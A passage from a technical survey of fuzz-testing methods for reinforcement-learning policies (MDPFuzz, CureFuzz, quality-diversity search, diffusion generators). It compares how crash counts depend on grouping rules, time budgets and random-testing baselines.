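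Computing densities takes negligible time in CARLA, where one episode can take many seconds, but in fast simulators it can take longer than the test itself. In every environment except CARLA, the replication found that MDPFuzz spent more time on densities than on running the policy. Ablated MDPFuzz omits the density model. It selects seeds by sensitivity and keeps a new scenario only if its reward is lower than the seed's, so it has little to do after an episode beyond comparing the two rewards.

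Pang and colleagues report that on ACAS Xu the ablated version found almost no new crashes after four hours, and then stopped because it had no seed scenarios left. The published procedure never removes a seed from the corpus, so their program must have included a rule that the paper does not describe.

### CureFuzz and prediction error

He and colleagues kept the overall loop but replaced the density model with a cheaper measure of novelty. They borrowed it from reinforcement learning, where researchers use it to reward a policy for exploring unfamiliar states. It needs two small neural networks with the same architecture. One, the target, has random weights that never change. The other, the predictor, learns to produce the same output as the target for every state the fuzzer encounters. The prediction error for a state *s* is

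error(s) = ‖T(s) − P(s)‖²

where *T*(*s*) and *P*(*s*) are the outputs of the target and the predictor.

The target's output is an arbitrary but fixed function of the state, which the predictor can only learn from examples. Suppose the target returns (0.7, −0.2) for a certain state, and the untrained predictor returns (0.1, 0.6). The error is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. After training on many similar states, the predictor might return (0.6, −0.1), and the error falls to 0.02. A large error therefore suggests that the fuzzer has seen few states like this one.

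Both networks in CureFuzz receive the same state, and the error depends only on how familiar that state is. The algorithm does not predict the next states of an episode, although He and colleagues describe it that way in their introduction. CureFuzz therefore ignores the order of states. If a robot passes through familiar postures in an unfamiliar sequence, its trajectory counts as familiar. The pair mixture in MDPFuzz could in principle detect the unfamiliar sequence.

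The complete procedure is:

1. Create the target and the predictor with random weights, and freeze the target.
2. Run the policy on random scenarios for two hours and store them in the corpus. For the two fastest environments, He and colleagues shortened this stage to an hour for ACAS Xu and half an hour for Coop Navi.
3. Calculate the energy of each seed and pick one with a probability proportional to it.
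4. Mutate the seed and run the policy from the new scenario.
5. Calculate the prediction error for every state of the trajectory. The average is the scenario's novelty, *i*. Train the predictor on the same states.
6. If the policy crashed, add the scenario to the list of crashes.
7. Otherwise, keep the scenario as a new seed if its novelty exceeds a preset threshold or its reward is lower than its parent's. Discard it if neither is true.
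8. Go back to step 3 until twelve hours have passed.

Averaging over the trajectory can hide a brief but important event. Suppose five states in a 200-state episode have an error of 1 and the rest have an error of 0.02. The average is 0.044, just over twice the error of a completely familiar drive, even though those five states might show the car sliding sideways for the first time.

### The energy of a CureFuzz seed

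In MDPFuzz, novelty helps to decide only which scenarios enter the corpus. In CureFuzz, it also affects how often the fuzzer picks them afterwards. The energy of a seed combines three signals:

E = e^(−αr) + e^(βi) + γr′

Here *r* is the cumulative reward and *i* the novelty. He and colleagues call *r′* "robustness", though a high value means the policy's behaviour is fragile. To measure it, the fuzzer alters the scenario slightly, runs the policy again and calculates the distance between the two final states. For a car, *r′* is low if the two runs end half a metre apart and high if they end in different streets. MDPFuzz measures the same kind of instability through the reward. The factors α, β and γ weight the signals, and this γ is unrelated to the earlier ones.

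The table compares three invented seeds with α = 0.01, β = 1 and γ = 0.1.

| Seed | r | i | r′ | e^(−αr) | e^(βi) | γr′ | Energy | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.37 | 1.11 | 0.20 | 1.67 | 21% |
| Low reward | −50 | 0.1 | 2 | 1.65 | 1.11 | 0.20 | 2.95 | 37% |
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.37 | 2.72 | 0.20 | 3.29 | 42% |

Because the formula adds the three signals, a seed needs to score highly on only one of them. A scenario in which the policy does well can still receive many mutations if its trajectory is unfamiliar.

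The exponentials have two side effects. First, novelty can't be negative, so the middle term is at least 1 and every seed keeps some chance of selection, unlike a seed with zero sensitivity in MDPFuzz. Second, the first term grows very fast as rewards become more negative. With α = 0.01, a reward of −500 contributes 148 and would outweigh all three seeds in the table many times over. The tester therefore has to choose scaling factors that suit the rewards of each environment.

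### The cost of CureFuzz and its exhausted corpus

He and colleagues timed the analysis that each fuzzer performs per test, excluding the episode itself:

| Environment | MDPFuzz (seconds) | CureFuzz (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 0.855 | 0.008 |
| CARLA, imitation learning | 0.985 | 0.005 |
| BipedalWalker | 0.970 | 0.011 |
| ACAS Xu | 0.231 | 0.005 |
| Coop Navi | 0.033 | 0.006 |

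A pass through two small networks evidently takes much less computation than evaluating hundreds of mixture densities. The figures do not include the extra episode needed to measure *r′*. Kang and colleagues saw a larger overhead in their own runs and attribute it to training the predictor. On BipedalWalker, CureFuzz stopped within eight hours after about 87,000 tests, an average of at most a third of a second per test. An episode in random testing took about a tenth of a second on the same machine.

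Kang and colleagues blame aggressive removal of seeds for the early stop. On Mountain Car, CureFuzz ran out of seeds to mutate within four hours. The procedure published by He and colleagues contains no rule for removing seeds, so the program again does something that the paper leaves out. On BipedalWalker, CureFuzz started from 1,000 scenarios and found 1,000 crashes on average, with practically no variation between runs. That would fit a rule that removes a seed once one of its mutations has led to a crash. Such a rule prevents the fuzzer from collecting the same crash repeatedly, but it also ends the search when no seeds are left, even if time remains.

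### Quality-diversity search

In MDPFuzz and CureFuzz, novelty is one of the reasons to keep a scenario. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) organises the whole search around variety. It adapts quality-diversity optimisation, a family of evolutionary algorithms that roboticists use to find many different solutions to one problem, such as several ways for a robot to leave a maze.

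The tester first chooses a few numbers, called behaviour descriptors, that summarise how the policy acted in an episode. For BipedalWalker, Mazouni and colleagues use the robot's distance from the goal and the angle of its body, both averaged over the episode. The algorithm MAP-Elites uses these two numbers as the axes of a grid of 50 by 50 cells, called the archive. Each cell can hold one scenario.

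The search begins with 1,000 random scenarios. It then picks scenarios from the archive, mutates them, runs the policy on them, and finds the cell that matches each new episode. If the cell is empty, the search stores the new scenario there. If it is occupied, the search keeps whichever of the two scenarios has the lower cumulative reward.

Suppose that the robot leans forward through most of an episode and earns 40 points. The search stores this scenario in an empty cell, then replaces it with a second that produces almost the same lean and progress but earns only −20. A third scenario makes the robot lean back and earns 150. The search keeps it despite its higher reward because it belongs in a different cell. The search can later mutate this third scenario, which a search for low rewards alone would have discarded, and may find a backward fall.

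The archive therefore holds the worst performance found for each type of behaviour, which isn't always a crash. Mazouni and colleagues apply the oracle to every episode and filter the archive for crashes at the end. A harmless episode can even replace a crash. If a robot falls late and finishes with 180 points, an upright robot in the same cell with only 50 will replace it. A tester who wants every crash needs to keep a separate list.

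Novelty Search, another algorithm that Mazouni and colleagues adapted, ignores the reward. It scores a scenario by the average distance between its behaviour and the three most similar behaviours found so far, and looks for high scores. This keeps low but harmless rewards from misleading the search, but also leaves it with nothing to direct it towards failure.

Each test needs little extra computation, because the program only averages two numbers over the trajectory and looks up a cell, without running a second episode to measure sensitivity. The main difficulty is choosing the descriptors, which someone has to do for each environment, and the search can stall if they choose badly. When Mazouni and colleagues tried four pairs of descriptors on BipedalWalker, Novelty Search found from about 20% fewer crashes than random testing to 90% more, depending on the pair. MAP-Elites was much less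 affected because reward also guides its search.

Descriptors also determine which scenarios the search counts as different. In Lunar Lander, they record where and how fast the spacecraft first touches the ground. Two landings at different spots therefore occupy different cells, even if both spacecraft then slide into the same ridge. If the same kind of touchdown leads to two different crashes, both fall in the same cell and the search keeps only one.

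The search may also concentrate its tests in a few regions. Lin and colleagues observed this in a quality-diversity fuzzer that chooses a group of scenarios at random but always runs the one with the lowest reward. The fuzzer found many failures, but Lin and colleagues warn that it can miss failures outside those regions.

The original method also assumes a deterministic simulator, so that each scenario produces one behaviour and belongs to one cell. In a random simulator, the same scenario could land in a different cell on each run. Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues address this in a later journal article by using random runs to define a behaviour space that does not depend on the task. That would also remove the need to invent descriptors for every environment.

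### Generating scenarios with a diffusion model

The fuzzers described so far all create new scenarios by changing old ones. *Generative model-based testing on decision-making policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators, to generate them. During training, a program adds random noise to example scenarios in small steps until nothing recognisable remains, and the network learns to undo each step. Afterwards, it can turn pure noise into a new scenario.

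The generator can propose scenarios far from any earlier one, so the search doesn't have to move through the scenario space by small mutations. It also learns what scenarios normally look like, which should help keep its proposals valid without hand-written rules for each environment.

Li and colleagues direct the generator using the novelty of an episode's final state. Kang and colleagues describe this as fine-tuning. After the initial training, the generator receives a reward when its scenario leads to an unfamiliar final state, which makes it more likely to produce similar scenarios. He and colleagues object that this ignores everything that happens before the final state. If two cars reach the same junction, one after a smooth drive and the other after three near misses, the reward does not distinguish between them.

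The method takes a lot of computation because it retrains its generator in every iteration of the test campaign. The fuzzers do no such retraining, so He et al. left the method out of their timing comparison.

The generator can also get stuck at the edge of the scenario space. Lin and colleagues found that its training failed to converge, as other users had reported, and that it then proposed scenarios outside the legal range. They used Li and colleagues' own remedy, which moves each illegal value to the nearest legal one. If positions must lie between −1 and 1, proposals of 1.3 and 1.8 both become 1, so many different proposals produce the same few tests. This may explain why He and colleagues saw the method's crashes in Coop Navi mostly near the edges of the playing field. Such crashes are real, but a search that keeps returning to the edges tests fewer scenarios in the middle.

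### Stopping familiar episodes early

SeqDivFuzz, a fuzzer from 2023, tries to save simulator time by stopping episodes that resemble earlier ones. It checks whether an episode is new while the episode is still running, whereas MDPFuzz and CureFuzz run each episode to its end before checking.

According to Kang and colleagues, the fuzzer compares the states so far with a sample of reference trajectories, called golden sequences. It uses a Siamese network, which passes two inputs through identical copies of one network and measures how far apart the outputs are. The fuzzer then takes a vote across several comparisons to decide whether to continue. Suppose that a walking robot has completed 60 of 300 steps and most comparisons show that its movement is similar to the reference trajectories. The fuzzer ends the episode and can use the remaining 240 steps for another scenario.

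Whether stopping episodes early saves time overall depends on the simulator. If half of all episodes stop halfway, the fuzzer saves a quarter of its simulation time. In CARLA, where an episode took Kang and colleagues about 18 seconds, that is 4.5 seconds per test, enough for many comparisons. On BipedalWalker, where an episode takes a tenth of a second, it is only 0.025 seconds. SeqDivFuzz completed about 7,400 tests there before it ran out of seeds within eight hours, so each test took up to four seconds on average, and the comparisons evidently took far more time than they saved.

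Early stopping can also make the fuzzer miss failures, most likely those that occur late in an episode, and a faster computer wouldn't remove this risk. An episode that begins like many others can still end in a new kind of crash. For example, if a mutation changes only the last hurdle on the robot's track, the fuzzer may stop the run before the robot reaches it.

Like CureFuzz, SeqDivFuzz removes seeds aggressively and stops when none are left.

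### Predicting failures before running them

The simulator is the slowest part of most campaigns, and one way to use it less is to predict a scenario's outcome without running the policy. *DreamTest* (2026) trains a world model, a network that imitates how the environment responds, and uses it to estimate which scenarios will fail. A search algorithm uses these estimates to look through many candidates and sends only the most promising ones to the real simulator. The search can rank the candidates, recombine good ones as in a genetic algorithm, or change one scenario step by step as long as the predicted risk rises.

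The search uses predicted failure as its signal, so evaluating a candidate takes one prediction instead of a full episode. The tester must first collect episodes and train the model. Pang and colleagues had rejected an earlier method of this kind, which trained a classifier on crashes recorded while a policy was still learning. They argued that such a predictor depends heavily on past data, so it has trouble finding new kinds of crashes. If the training data contains crashes only at junctions, the model may predict a low risk for every motorway scenario. The search would then never run those scenarios in the simulator, and the error would go undetected.

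*DreamTest* examines this weakness by testing its predictions on scenarios unlike those in the training data. It also compares single models with groups of ten independently trained models, whose averaged predictions should depend less on any one model's errors.

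## How crashes are counted

Twelve hours of fuzzing can produce thousands of crashes, many of them nearly identical. Developers want to know how many separate weaknesses these crashes reveal, but nobody can determine that number by inspecting the neural network. Researchers so far use various rules to decide when two crashes count as different, and the choice of rule can reduce the count from 295 to 10.

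### How duplicates inflate software crash counts

For ordinary software, *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) treats two crashing inputs as evidence of the same bug if one minimal fix stops both crashes. Klees and colleagues applied this definition to cxxfilt, a small utility for programmers. AFL and a variant called AFLFast had produced 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL classed as "unique". The researchers built 812 later versions of cxxfilt and ran every input on each version to see which change stopped the crash. Nine fixes stopped the crashes for almost all the inputs.

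AFL calls a crash unique if the run takes a branch that no earlier crash took, or skips one that all earlier crashes took. It therefore counts a bug many times if the program can reach it by many routes. Another common rule, stack hashing, groups crashes by the last few function calls before them. It sorted the same crashes into 595 groups, still 66 times the number of bugs, and about 16% of those groups mixed crashes from different bugs. One bug, which only two inputs triggered, had no group of its own, so a tester who kept one crash per group could have missed it.

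One of the nine bugs accounted for 31,103 of the inputs and another for two. *FuzzerAid* (2022) reports a similar imbalance, with some bugs producing more than 2,000 crashes within two hours and others fewer than 100. A crash total therefore mostly measures how easy the most common bugs are to trigger.

Duplicate crashes can also distort comparisons between fuzzers. AFLFast found far more "unique" crashes than AFL, but only slightly more bugs per run, a difference that could be due to chance. In *SoK*, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) re-ran MemLock, a fuzzer that looks for inputs that exhaust a program's memory. MemLock produced many more "unique" crashes than AFL on three programs, but its crashes came from three bugs and AFL's from four.

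### Why a policy has no equivalent of a bug fix

Developers repair a policy by training it further, which changes many weights at once. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, trained three policies further on the failures that their searches had found, and the policies learned to handle them. If a round of training counted as one fix, all the failures it corrected would count as a single bug. Klees and colleagues had a similar problem with an update to cxxfilt that contained several repairs. They split it into five fixes by hand, but nobody knows how to do that with a change to hundreds of thousands of weights.

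Researchers group a policy's crashes by how similar their starting situations or trajectories are. This assumes that similar crashes have similar causes. In 2018, Manès and colleagues wrote that they knew of no direct test of that assumption for stack hashing, which was already widely used.

### Counting scenarios and trajectories

The simplest count is the number of crashing scenarios on the fuzzer's list. Kang and colleagues use a rule that sounds stricter. They count only crashes that their validation policy avoided, and they treat two crashes as distinct if the starting situation or the trajectory differs. They argue that a car may hit the same obstacle from two slightly different positions because of two different flaws, such as misjudging the situation and reacting too slowly.

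Two crashes can come from different flaws, but the rule counts both even when they come from the same one. In Mountain Car, where only the starting position varies, even a tiny shift gives a new scenario and a new trajectory. Almost every crash in a continuous space is therefore unique, and the rule removes only exact repeats. In a simulator with uncontrolled randomness, it may miss even some of those, because running the same scenario twice can give two trajectories.

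### Counting grid cells

He et al. divide the range of each dimension into a fixed number of bins, which turns the space into a grid, and count all crashes in the same cell as one distinct crash. The table gives their averages over five runs; "diffusion" refers to the generative method of Li et al.

| Policy | Fuzzer | Crashes | Cells, 5 bins | Cells, 10 bins | Cells, 100 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
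| CARLA, reinforcement learning | CureFuzz | 295 | 10.0 | 30.2 | 89.4 |
| | MDPFuzz | 120 | 9.0 | 17.8 | 29.8 |
| | Diffusion | 158 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 20.6 |
| CARLA, imitation learning | CureFuzz | 181 | 10.0 | 27.5 | 60.0 |
| | MDPFuzz | 86 | 9.0 | 14.4 | 21.6 |
| | Diffusion | 113 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 23.4 |
| ACAS Xu | CureFuzz | 268 | 12.0 | 13.6 | 17.0 |
| Coop Navi | CureFuzz | 85 | 83.5 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
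| BipedalWalker | CureFuzz | 658 | no bins | no bins | no bins |

CureFuzz's lead over MDPFuzz on the first CARLA policy depends heavily on the grid. With 5 bins it finds 11% more distinct crashes, and with 100 bins it finds three times as many. The order of MDPFuzz and the diffusion method can also change with how crashes are counted. On the same policy, the diffusion method finds more crashes than MDPFuzz but fills fewer cells at every bin size. On the imitation-learning policy, it fills fewer cells than MDPFuzz with 5 or 10 bins and slightly more with 100, though that last difference is well within the margin of error.

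The number of dimensions matters as much as the number of bins. A Coop Navi scenario contains 12 numbers, so five bins for each give about 244 million cells, and almost every crash falls in its own cell. An ACAS Xu encounter has only four numbers. Even with 100 bins for each, its 268 crashes fall in just 17 cells, about 16 per cell, which suggests that many of them start from almost the same encounter.

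For CARLA, the grid cannot include all 406 numbers of the scenario. Even at the coarsest setting, it would then have 5⁴⁰⁶ cells, too many for any search to cover the 8% that He and colleagues report for CureFuzz. Two crashes in the same cell may therefore differ in the positions of dozens of vehicles. For BipedalWalker, He and colleagues use no bins because the ground types are already separate categories. All 658 crashes count as distinct, even if two tracks differ only in a stretch that the robot never reached.

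Mazouni and colleagues instead divide the policy's behaviour into a 50-by-50 grid, called an archive, and count the cells that contain at least one failure. As a check, they also measure how spread out the failures' final states are by averaging the distance from each one to its three nearest neighbours. In Lunar Lander the two measures disagreed. MAP-Elites found failures in 189% more cells than random testing did, but the final states of the failures found by the quality-diversity searches were up to 30% closer together. The spacecraft probably touched down in many different ways and then hit the same part of the landscape.

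### Counting clusters

Clustering groups crashes by how similar they are, instead of using a grid's fixed boundaries. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) does this in two standard steps. Principal component analysis first replaces the many numbers that describe each crash with a few combinations of them that keep most of the variation. K-means then divides the crashes into *k* groups, each around its own centre. Kang and colleagues adopt this method for both starting situations and trajectories. They call the number of clusters *input diversity* for starting situations and *output diversity* for trajectories.

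The tester still has to choose *k*. For each crash, let *a* be its average distance to the other members of its cluster, and *b* its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A silhouette value near 1 means the crash fits its own cluster much better than any other. Biagiola and Tonella start with two clusters and accept a larger number only if the average silhouette is at least 20% higher than the best so far. They chose this margin to filter out random fluctuations, and both later studies adopted it.

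The rule never returns fewer than two clusters. Kang and colleagues report 36 diversity averages, of which 20 are exactly 2.0, with no variation between runs. One of these is the output diversity of MDPFuzz's 291 crashes in CARLA, which they take as a sign that the crashes are highly similar. The crashes may be, but the method would also return 2 for a single kind of crash, or for several kinds that overlap. If two clusters have a silhouette score above 0.83, the count cannot increase, because the silhouette cannot exceed 1 and so no other number of clusters can score 20% higher.

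Input diversity often doesn't match output diversity. In BipedalWalker, the walker can fall the same way on varied terrain and in different ways on similar terrain. SeqDivFuzz's 97 crashes came from 8 clusters of tracks but formed only 2 clusters of trajectories, while the quality-diversity fuzzer's 7,330 crashes came from 2 clusters of tracks and formed about 16 clusters of trajectories.

How a program prepares trajectories also affects the clusters. Biagiola and Tonella, and later Bartlett and colleagues, add zeros to the end of short trajectories until all have the same length. If two robots stumble in the same way, one at step 60 and the other at step 250, most of the first trajectory is zeros, and the algorithm may put the two falls in different clusters because of their timing.

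Counting clusters instead of individual failures can also reverse the ranking of search methods. Bartlett and colleagues compared two searches on a policy that parks a car. INDAGO looks only for likely failures, while INDAGO-Nexus also looks for variety. INDAGO found more failures (a median of 14.5 against 10) but fewer clusters (5 against 7). In a driving task, the cluster count varied much more relative to its median than the failure count did. Over 50 runs, one version of INDAGO-Nexus found a median of 31 failures, with an interquartile range of about 6, and a median of 5 clusters, with an interquartile range of 6.

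If a program clusters each fuzzer's crashes separately, the groups don't correspond, and one fuzzer's five clusters may lie inside a single cluster of the other. Biagiola and Tonella avoid this by clustering the failures from all methods together. They then report each method's coverage, the share of clusters in which it has at least one failure, and its entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ k

Here pᵢ is the share of the method's failures that fall in cluster *i*. With two clusters, a method whose ten failures split five and five has an entropy of 1, and one whose failures split nine and one has an entropy of 0.47. Both methods have full coverage, but the second has lower entropy because it found one of the clusters only once.

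### Six crashes under every rule

Suppose a driving scenario is a single number, the position of a parked van on a 100-metre road, and a fuzzer finds six crashes in a deterministic simulator. To keep the arithmetic short, the car's sideways position at impact stands for its whole trajectory.

| Crash | Van's position (m) | What the car hits | Sideways position at impact (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41.0 | Van | 0.0 |
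| B | 41.0 | Van | 0.0 |
| C | 42.2 | Van | 0.1 |
| D | 39.8 | Van | −0.1 |
| E | 64.0 | Right-hand fence | 3.0 |
| F | 78.0 | Left-hand fence | −3.0 |

A and B are the same test run twice. The rules give these totals:

| Rule | Count |
|---|---|
| Crashing tests | 6 |
| Different scenario or trajectory | 5 |
| Scenario grid, 5 bins of 20 m | 3 |
| Scenario grid, 10 bins of 10 m | 4 |
| Scenario grid, 100 bins of 1 m | 5 |
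| Behaviour grid, cells 1 m wide | 4 |
| Input clusters | 2 |
| Output clusters | 2 |
| What the car hits | 3 |

The coarsest grid gives the same total as sorting the crashes by what the car hits, but this is a coincidence. The grid separates D from the almost identical A because a boundary at 40 metres lies between them, and it puts the two fence crashes in one cell.

For the output clusters, the average silhouette is 0.57 with two clusters and 0.64 with three (a crash alone in its cluster scores 0 by convention). Three clusters fit better and match the three kinds of collision, but the 14% improvement is below the 20% margin, so the rule keeps two clusters and groups one of the fence crashes with the van crashes.

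### Whether clusters match causes

Kang and colleagues checked their clusters against actual falls of the walking robot. For a sample of crashes, they made heatmaps showing how much each part of the robot's input contributed to its decisions at each step. The paper presents four examples, two from each of two clusters. In the first two, the robot is slow, has unstable support and falls forward. In the other two, it leans back, fails to recover its footing and falls backward. Kang and colleagues conclude that different clusters correspond to different root causes, but add that the method reflects the diversity of crashes only "to some degree".

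The examples show that the clusters can separate visibly different falls. They are weak evidence about causes, because the algorithm clustered the trajectories, which include the direction of the fall. For example, two robots may both fall forward, one because it lifted its foot too late and the other because it misjudged the height of a stump. Four falls from two clusters are also weak evidence about the remaining clusters, since several fuzzers produced 13 or more clusters on this task.

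*Dynasto* (2026), a study of driving systems, clustered about 200 unique failures into about 12 patterns for each system. The researchers then watched recordings from the clusters and confirmed that unsafe driving by the tested car had caused the failures. A developer can review 12 patterns more easily than 200 failures, though a pattern may have more than one cause.

A stronger test would need causes that the tester knows in advance. For example, a developer could run one copy of the policy with one of the robot's distance sensors disabled and another with a weakened knee motor, then check whether clustering separates the two sets of falls. Software researchers have built benchmarks this way, planting bugs that produce a recognizable signal when triggered. However, Schloegel and colleagues warn that planted bugs are often easier to find than real ones, and a disabled sensor may likewise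 cause cruder falls than a flaw from training.

### Time budgets and test budgets

A crash count also depends on when the search stops. Most of these studies allow twelve hours, which favours fast computers and fast code. In experiments by He and colleagues, MDPFuzz found 126 crashes on BipedalWalker in that time. Kang and colleagues ran an updated version for twelve hours, on a policy trained with the same algorithm, and found 11,945, about 95 times as many. The older version spent 0.97 seconds on analysis per test, so it could have completed at most about 44,500 tests, while the updated one completed about 359,000. The extra speed accounts for a factor of at least eight in the gap. The rest may come from differences in hardware, settings or step limits.

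In their replication of MDPFuzz, Mazouni, Spieker, Gotlieb and Acher gave each method 5,000 tests, including 1,000 for the initial sampling, instead of a fixed amount of time. The result doesn't depend on the computer's speed, but it also doesn't reflect how long each method takes. A tester with a deadline would care about the time MDPFuzz spends on its density model.

Counting the test budget in episodes would also be fairer than counting it in scenarios. Ablated MDPFuzz runs a second episode for each scenario it keeps, so 5,000 scenarios can require almost 10,000 episodes, while random testing needs only 5,000.

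Even with a sensible budget, comparing fuzzers at a single stopping point can mislead. On one program that Klees and colleagues tested, AFL was significantly ahead of AFLFast after six hours but behind after 24.

### Measures of efficiency

Crash yield is the number of crashes divided by the number of scenarios tested. Multiplied by throughput, it gives the number of crashes per hour:

crashes per hour = scenarios per hour × crash yield

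On BipedalWalker, the updated MDPFuzz tested about 29,900 scenarios per hour with a yield of 3.3%, and found about 995 crashes per hour. The quality-diversity fuzzer had a higher yield, 5.6%, but tested only 11,000 scenarios per hour, so it found about 611 crashes per hour. Yield would matter more if the simulator were so slow that all fuzzers ran at the same speed.

Kang and colleagues also report generations per crash, which they define as the average number of mutations needed to trigger each crash. Three fuzzers, including MDPFuzz, needed about one on Mountain Car. But MDPFuzz ran 446,376 tests there and found 5,861 crashes, or one per 76 tests, so the measure cannot include all the failed attempts. It probably counts the mutations that lead from an initial seed to the crash. If so, it shows how close the crashes are to the initial corpus but gives little indication of how much testing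 it took to find them.

The area under the discovery curve rewards a fuzzer for finding crashes early. If N(t) is the number of crashes found by time *t*, the area for a campaign of length *T* is

A = ∫₀ᵀ N(t) dt

If a fuzzer finds 100 crashes at a steady pace over twelve hours, the area under its curve of cumulative crashes is 600 crash-hours. The area rises to 1,150 crash-hours if the fuzzer finds all 100 at a steady pace in the first hour, because the curve then stays at 100 for the other eleven.

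The published areas seem to leave out the hours after a fuzzer stops. CureFuzz stopped within four hours on Mountain Car, after finding 1,045 crashes. Extending its curve over the remaining eight hours would add at least 8,360 crash-hours, but Kang and colleagues report a total of only 943. Leaving out those hours lowers the score of a fuzzer that finishes early, which defeats the purpose of the measure.

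### What to report with a crash count

A reader can interpret a crash count only with the following details:

- the oracle and the step limit, with collisions, falls and timeouts listed separately;
- the number of crashes before any grouping, and the exact grouping rule, including the dimensions and bin widths of a grid or the way the tester chose the number of clusters;
- the number of scenarios and episodes, including initial sampling and sensitivity measurements;
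- the running time, the hardware, and the time at which the fuzzer stopped if it ran out of seeds;
- the number of independent runs and the spread between them.

Single runs are especially unreliable. On one program, Klees and colleagues saw an AFL run find just over 1,200 crashing inputs and an AFLFast run find about 800, but the medians over 30 runs were 400 for AFL and about 1,250 for AFLFast. Schloegel and colleagues point out that with three runs per fuzzer, the most common significance test can never reach the usual 5% level, even if every run of one fuzzer beats every run of the other. They recommend at least ten runs. Results also vary widely for policy fuzzers. MDPFuzz found an average of 291 crashes in CARLA over five runs, with a standard deviation of about 160.

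Testers should also publish the crashing scenarios, with their trajectories and random seeds. Other researchers can then apply a different grid or clustering method to the same crashes, and a developer can replay a few from each group to see whether they seem to come from the same mistake.

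## Whether guided search beats random testing

The original MDPFuzz and CureFuzz papers did not report how many crashes random testing found, so their results don't show whether guidance helps. Later experiments added this baseline, and random testing beat most fuzzers in fast simulators. The best guided fuzzer clearly beat random testing in BipedalWalker. It also found more crashes on average in CARLA, but its results varied too much between runs to show that it was better there.

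### MDPFuzz with and without its density model

Pang and colleagues ran MDPFuzz for twelve hours on each of five policies and found 598 crashes.

| Policy | Mutated scenarios | Crashes | Crash yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 3,587 | 164 | 4.6% |
| CARLA, imitation learning | 3,160 | 89 | 2.8% |
| BipedalWalker | 6,695 | 129 | 1.9% |
| ACAS Xu | 161,628 | 136 | 0.08% |
| Coop Navi | 530,805 | 80 | 0.02% |

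In a later experiment on BipedalWalker by Kang and colleagues, random testing found avoidable crashes in 1.8% of scenarios. MDPFuzz's 1.9% is hardly better. The comparison is rough, because although both experiments used a policy trained with the same algorithm and a limit of 300 steps, the tracks may have been drawn differently.

Pang and colleagues used an ablated MDPFuzz, which has no density model, as their baseline. Starting from the same corpus, it found far fewer crashes than the full version. In ACAS Xu, however, the two were close until the ablated version ran out of seeds, after which the full version found 37 more crashes. Much of the gap in that environment therefore comes from the ablated version stopping early.

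Pang and colleagues also argue that random mutation rarely provokes unusual behaviour. In their plots, neuron activations from randomly mutated runs overlapped with those from normal runs, while activations from crashes were separate. But most random runs end without a crash, so their activations would look normal anyway. A fair test would have compared the fuzzer's crashes with crashes found by random testing.

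### CureFuzz and its ablation

He et al. compared CureFuzz with MDPFuzz and with the diffusion method, which generates new scenarios instead of mutating old ones. They also ran CureFuzz without its novelty signal, the prediction error. The table gives the average number of crashes in twelve hours.

| Policy | MDPFuzz | Diffusion | CureFuzz | CureFuzz without novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 120 | 158 | 295 | 46 |
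| CARLA, imitation learning | 86 | 113 | 181 | 53 |
| BipedalWalker | 126 | 281 | 658 | 367 |
| ACAS Xu | 183 | 138 | 268 | 46 |
| Coop Navi | 52 | 185 | 85 | 29 |

CureFuzz beat MDPFuzz by more than the margins of error on all five policies. It lost only to the diffusion method in Coop Navi.

Without its novelty signal, CureFuzz found between 44% and 84% fewer crashes. In BipedalWalker, this reduced version still found almost three times as many crashes as MDPFuzz, so novelty cannot explain all of CureFuzz's lead there. Its much faster analysis probably explains part of it.

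The ablation may also exaggerate the value of novelty. The novelty term in CureFuzz's energy formula also helps keep a few seeds with very low rewards from taking up most of the search, so some of the crashes lost in the ablation may be due to a less balanced choice of seeds.

He et al. used the official release of MDPFuzz, where the replication found the Coop Navi errors, so their MDPFuzz figure for that game may be unreliable. They also report crash totals without the number of tests, so readers cannot calculate crashes per test and compare that rate with a policy's failure rate.

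### What the 2024 replication found

Mazouni and Gotlieb tested the value of the density model twice, first with the released MDPFuzz code and then with their own.

In the first stage, they corrected the errors in the released code and ran each fuzzer three times on the original environments. The release contained an ablated version of MDPFuzz only for BipedalWalker, and that version still calculated densities it never used. They therefore built an ablated version for each environment by disabling everything related to density.

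The ablated version found more crashes than the full version in ACAS Xu, BipedalWalker and Coop Navi, but fewer in CARLA. Much of the difference came from speed. Outside CARLA, the ablated version ran as many tests in less than six hours as the full version ran in twelve. In CARLA, where runs lasted 24 hours instead of twelve, the ablated version took 16 hours to match the full version's number of tests.

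Pang and colleagues recommended by email leaving the density calculations running in the ablated version, so Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that they had done so themselves. This would have removed the ablated version's speed advantage, but it would not explain why that version did worse than the full one, because in the second stage the ablated version did at least as well with the same number of tests.

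For that second stage, Mazouni and Gotlieb rewrote both fuzzers and added random testing and three more tasks: Lunar Lander, the taxi grid world, and Cart Pole, in which a cart balances a pole. They gave each method 5,000 tests, of which the fuzzers used 1,000 for initial sampling. They ran each method five times, or three times in CARLA.

MDPFuzz without its density model found 175% more crashes than the full version in ACAS Xu and 33% more in CARLA. The ACAS Xu figure is uncertain because the results without the model varied widely between runs. On the other tasks, the two versions performed about equally. Mazouni and Gotlieb also tried 20 combinations of the number of mixture components and the update rate, and none made the density model worthwhile.

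In CARLA, the full version won in the first stage but lost in the second. The two stages tested slightly different density models, since only the released program caps the density ratios. The cap may have helped in CARLA, or three runs per fuzzer may have been too few for a stable result.

Both fuzzers beat random testing on six of the seven tasks. This is the replication's best evidence for guidance, but it depends on counting scenarios instead of episodes. If a fuzzer kept half of its 4,000 mutated scenarios, its sensitivity measurements would bring the total to 8,000 episodes, and it would have to find over 60% more crashes than random testing to come out ahead per episode.

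Random testing is not always the fastest method, either. In ACAS Xu, it was surprisingly slow because the program Mazouni and Gotlieb had borrowed from the original release took longer to generate a new encounter than to mutate an old one.

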